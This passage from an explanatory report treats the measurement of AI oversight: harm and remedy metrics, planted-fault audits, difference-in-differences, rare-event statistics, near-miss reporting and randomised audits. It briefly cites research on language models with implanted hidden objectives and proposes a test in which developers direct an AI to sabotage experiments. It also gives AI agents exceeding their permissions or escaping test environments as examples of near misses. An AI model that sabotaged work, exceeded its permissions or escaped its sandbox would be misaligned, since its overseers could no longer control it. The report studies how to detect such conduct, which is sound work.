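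| Detection time and correction time | Days from first harm to detection; days from detection to correction | System logs, complaints, repair records | Date the first harm late | Operates (detection); changes decisions (correction) |
| Remedy rate | Harmed people who obtained a remedy / all harmed people | Case files and a rechecked random sample | Count only people who complained | Repairs harm |
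| Harm rate | Harmful outcomes / decisions or users | Rechecked random sample and usage logs | Define harm narrowly, or add easy decisions | Reduces harm |

Suppose the hardware chain uses 20 AI systems and has reviewed 15 of them, so its coverage is 75%. If its inventory lists only 16 systems, it can report 94%. Coverage can also stay the same while the reviews become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that the output of leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers commented less per line of code.

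The change rate is hard to interpret at either extreme. A rate near zero is ambiguous in the same way as a committee's record of never rejecting a tool, and a very high rate may mean that teams leave obvious faults for the reviewers to find. Requiring each team to file its launch plan before the review helps, because others can then see what the review changed.

Average detection time leaves out harms that nobody has found yet. When an organisation discovers a two-year-old fault, its average gets worse, even though finding the fault is an improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research, separates time to discovery by the severity of the defect. This at least keeps many quickly found minor faults from hiding a serious one that took months to find.

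The remedy rate depends heavily on whom the organisation counts as harmed. If the chain wrongly rejects 100 older applicants, ten complain and eight of those get a new interview, the remedy rate is 8%. The chain could report 80% by counting only the people who complained.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries' AI policies on 25 criteria. Some are grouped under effectiveness, but the paper cautions that scores on these are not evidence that a policy caused any outcome.

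### Harm per conversation with a chatbot

The harm rate can fall while the amount of harm rises. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* works through an example about people in the US who turn to chatbots with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. It estimates how many such conversations took place, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them:

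- 2024: 2.4 million / 4 million = 60%
- 2025: 4 million / 12 million = 33%

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the total number of conversations of this kind tripled, so the share that were harmful nearly halved. A regulator would need both figures, because the count alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous, and the share alone could hide the fact that more people were getting bad replies.

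No one counted these conversations, so the researchers estimated the number of US chatbot users and applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For the harm rate, they used OpenAI's test results, which suggested that the share of acceptable replies had risen from about 40% to 92% by the end of 2025. The estimated fall in the harm rate therefore assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as OpenAI reported for its own. The tests also used difficult conversations, so the initial failure rate of about 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell.

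### Planting known faults

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting faults in the systems they review. Someone outside the review team adds the faults to copies of a system, mixes these with unaltered copies, and records what the reviewers report. The detection rate is the share of planted faults that the reviewers find.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many faults reviewers miss in real systems. If the hardware chain's auditor finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 80%. If the same auditor has found eight real faults, there were probably about ten in total (8 / 0.8), provided that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

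Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a test of this kind with an AI model as the auditor. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 copies with one flaw each. For example, some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, and others treated a known risk factor as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It had access to their predictions but not their inner workings, and it was not told which ones had flaws.

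GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%. The researchers' simple program found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

The false alarms were more troubling. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, and 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on models without planted flaws. Any such test needs to include systems without planted flaws, because an auditor that reports every possible problem will also report all the planted ones.

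A high detection rate doesn't show that reviewers would catch faults nobody has thought of. Liu and Yang's instructions named the three kinds of problem, most of the flaws were large, and the one that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about tests that implant hidden behaviour in language models, because the results may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Human auditors are even harder to test. In an earlier experiment described in *AuditBench* (2026), three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model, but the same teams could not repeat the test once they knew the answer.

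These tests measure whether a review can work, which is the second level, but not whether managers act on its findings. A company could test that too by planting a fault in a system due for launch, seeing whether anyone stops the launch, and removing the fault before any customer uses the system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a similar test in which AI developers direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether their normal oversight catches the sabotage.

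### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is a common method that uses a comparison group to estimate how much harm would have changed without the oversight. Suppose some employers introduce oversight of their hiring tools and others don't, and both groups start with 20 wrongful rejections per million decisions:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight introduced | 20 | 12 | −8 |
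| No oversight introduced | 20 | 17 | −3 |

- Estimated effect: −8 − (−3) = −5 per million decisions

Harm fell by eight where organisations introduced oversight, but it also fell by three where none did, perhaps because vendors had improved their software. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole fall of eight to oversight.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the oversight, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. They usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, as *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did in a study of software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but can't prove it. If the employers with oversight also replaced their personnel directors in the year oversight began, that change could make the groups diverge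 even after a decade of moving together.

Unequal detection breaks the method even when the true trends are parallel. Suppose the real number of wrongful rejections was 40 per million in both groups, and each group noticed half of them. Oversight then reduces the real number and also makes employers better at noticing:

| Group | Real harm before | Real harm after | Share noticed before | Share noticed after | Recorded before | Recorded after |
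|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight introduced | 40 | 24 | 50% | 75% | 20 | 18 |
| No oversight introduced | 40 | 34 | 50% | 50% | 20 | 17 |

- Real effect: (24 − 40) − (34 − 40) = −10
- Estimate from the records: (18 − 20) − (17 − 20) = +1

Oversight prevented ten wrongful rejections per million, but judging by the records, it caused one. A comparison group can't correct this detection effect, because measurement changed in only one group. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) demonstrated the same problem with simulated website traffic. The study design was valid for the true figures, but changes in how a platform estimated traffic distorted the result.

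The best solution is to measure harm the same way in both groups, for instance by having outside recruiters recheck a random sample of rejected CVs. If that is impossible, researchers can at least report a range for the effect. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024) derives upper and lower limits for cases where people under-report the outcome.

Decoupling causes a different error. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) warns that an estimate may have no clear causal meaning if researchers misrecord who received the treatment. Suppose half the employers that announced oversight never put it into practice. If practising oversight prevents ten wrongful rejections per million and announcing it alone prevents none, the study will find an average effect of five. That is a fair estimate of the effect of announcing oversight, but only half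 the effect of practising it. Researchers would need committee minutes and review records to tell the two kinds of employer apart.

### Rare events

Serious incidents are too rare at most organisations for a single year to reveal much. If they happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. For an organisation that expects two a year:

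- No incidents: e^(−2) = 13.5%
- One incident: 2 × e^(−2) = 27.1%
- At most one incident: 40.6%

If an organisation averages two serious incidents a year, a committee that does nothing has a 41% chance of seeing at most one in a given year, and its chair could then truthfully report a number at least 50% below the average. Even if the committee halved the expected number to one, there would still be a 26% chance of two or more.

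In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate driverless cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the cars went on sale. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher. Waymo's cars have covered close to that distance, at 270 million miles, but its finding concerns injury crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

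Injury rates at work have the same weakness. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data on the standard US injury rate. It found that recordable injuries were almost entirely random, and that using the rate to compare companies was statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. The problem is probably worse for AI incident rates, because many companies have far more injuries in a year than an AI developer has serious incidents.

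### Pooling and near misses

Researchers can reduce the role of luck by combining data from many organisations. Fifty organisations that each expect two serious incidents would expect 100 in total. If oversight had no effect, the chance of 80 or fewer would be about 2%, and the chance of 50 or fewer would be less than one in a million. A controlled study needs more organisations than this, because the comparison group's total also varies by chance. Pooling helps less if the organisations share a vendor, since one faulty update could cause incidents at all of them in the same week.

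Recording near misses is another way to get more data. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other sectors define incidents by clear criteria and include events that did no harm. Under US biosafety rules, for example, an organism's escape from containment counts as an incident even if nobody came close to falling ill. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI make near misses easy to report and protect the staff who report them.

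Nuclear power has the most developed system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the event reports that plants must submit and calculates how much each event raised the probability of core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a "precursor" if the increase is at least one in a million, and as "significant" if it is at least one in a thousand. Of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, 262 met the lower threshold and 26 met the higher one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

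Even precursor counts are small. The NRC identified 13 precursors in 2017, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) recorded six. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six. The NRC therefore looks for trends over ten years. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says the programme mainly aims to estimate the risk from all plants together rather than from each one.

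AI developers can't yet copy the most useful part of this system, because nobody has a reliable model of how likely a given near miss was to end in disaster. Suppose a company records 200 cases a year in which an AI agent exceeds its permissions, and one in 100 of them leads to serious harm. A fall from 200 cases to 120 would be far too large to attribute to chance, whereas a fall from two serious incidents to one would be almost no evidence of improvement. But to conclude from the drop in cases that the risk of serious harm had fallen, the company would have to know that the one-in-100 ratio had stayed the same and that staff were still reporting as diligently as before.

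Hallowell and colleagues also found no discernible link between recordable injuries and deaths, so common minor events may be a poor guide to rare serious ones. But SHP Online's *Safety Metrics* cites research on US mines in which past injury figures did predict future deaths in a very large dataset. For AI, it seems safest to count only near misses that share a cause with the harm in question. If the harm is break-ins, that would include an agent escaping its test environment but not a chatbot's spelling mistakes.

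### Staggered dates

If a rule reaches some organisations earlier than others, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that staggered adoption also lets researchers partly test some versions of the parallel-trends assumption, which they can't do when everyone in the treated group starts at once. Older regression methods automatically use early adopters as a comparison for later ones, which researchers have to avoid while the early adopters' results are still changing.

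California is about to create such an opportunity, though for cybersecurity audits rather than AI audits. According to California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that need an audit must certify that they have completed it by these dates:

- 1 April 2028 if they make over $100 million
- 1 April 2029 if they make between $50 million and $100 million
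- 1 April 2030 if they make less than $50 million

Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) explains that the largest businesses' first audits cover 2027. For about a year from April 2028, researchers could compare data breaches at businesses with revenue just above and just below $100 million, since these businesses should be fairly similar. The audits will probably also uncover breaches that businesses would otherwise have missed, so researchers would have to allow for better detection.

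The same regulations impose duties on businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, but these duties begin on 1 January 2027 for businesses of every size, so researchers will have no later-starting group within California for comparison. Staggering the start dates over two years and assigning them by lottery would have taken little extra effort and produced much better evidence.

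### Random audits

The experiments on pollution audits and workplace inspections show that regulators can choose whom to check by lottery. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) draws on experience with New York's bias audit law and proposes that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems. They would run each system alongside its developers and auditors to verify the data. The proposal is meant to deter dishonest reporting, but the lottery would also give researchers two comparable groups, and they could estimate the effect of re-examination if they measured harm in both.

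Bodkin and colleagues propose audits inside AI companies that test people rather than software. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the staff responsible must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they have to pause the work and any release that depends on it. A small number of random audits can reveal a widespread problem but will probably miss a single dangerous project. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If they would fail on only 2%, the chance falls to 29%, and reaching 99% would take 228 audits.

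An organisation that knows when an audit will happen can behave well just for that day. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates this behaviour under single, regular and randomly timed audits. It also includes an auditor who flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, and one who checks every later round after finding a suspicious gap. Following up suspicions makes sense for enforcement, but researchers should analyse follow-up audits separately because organisations under suspicion are not a random sample.

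Trials of this kind are expensive. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) suggests simulating many policies first to decide which ones deserve further assessment. This could save money, but a simulation can't replace a trial, because it includes only the reactions that its designers expect or their models generate.

### Comparisons around legal thresholds

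Many laws apply only to organisations above a certain size, so researchers can compare organisations just above the threshold with those just below it. A business with 251,000 customers is probably much like one with 249,000. For example, California's audit rule covers, among others, businesses with revenue above roughly $26 million that process the data of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive data of at least 50,000 consumers, according to Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026).

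Comparing organisations just above and just below a size threshold fails if they can choose their side. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) studied public contracts in Colombia, where larger contracts face stricter purchasing rules. Far more contracts than expected had estimated values just under the limits. These extra contracts made up 86% of all contracts within 5% below the small-purchase limit, and 63% of those just below the limit for a full tender. Officials who keep a contract below a limit probably differ from those who don't, so the two sides are no longer comparable. Researchers can check for this problem by plotting the number of organisations at each size and looking for a spike just below the threshold.

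AI rules offer few thresholds that are good for comparison. California's SB 53 sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, but it covers at most eight companies, which is too few to compare. Canada's impact scores provide many more cases, but departments score themselves and can see which answers would lower their level. Clearer rules may encourage gaming. In a simulation from *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), companies could learn where the legal boundary lay and copy one another's ways of staying near it. The regulator's ordinary adjustments reduced consumer harm only from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale.

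### What oversight costs

A review process that blocks every system prevents all the harm those systems could cause, so it will look best in a study that counts only harm. Researchers also need to count what people lost through delays and through useful systems that were never launched. The loss from a delay is its length in days multiplied by the benefit the system would have brought per day.

Suppose a hospital reviews ten systems, each of which would spot two dangerous infections a month that staff now miss. Each review takes two months, so the delays cause 40 missed infections (10 × 2 × 2). The reviewers find a fault in one system that would have made it miss one infection a month for three years, so they prevent 36 missed infections, and patients are slightly worse off overall. If each review took one month, the delays would cause 20 and the reviews would be clearly worthwhile.

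Managers who dislike oversight can exaggerate the delays it causes by blaming it for every late launch. The fair measure is how long the review delayed a system that was otherwise ready, which requires knowing when the engineers finished their own work.

Abandoned systems are harder to value because nobody sees what they would have done. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) describes how legal concerns can stop or slow AI projects, and how some organisations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Whether this is a loss depends on the project. An organisation could keep a list of the systems it dropped, with the reason and expected benefit for each, and later check how similar systems performed elsewhere.

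The EU's data protection law gives some idea of the size of such costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%, and another in which companies stored 26% less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The costs fell mainly on small companies, and large ones benefited as their markets became more concentrated. AI oversight could have the same uneven effect, which a study that reports only the average cost would not show, because a start-up with one product may have to write much the same documents as a company with a thousand.
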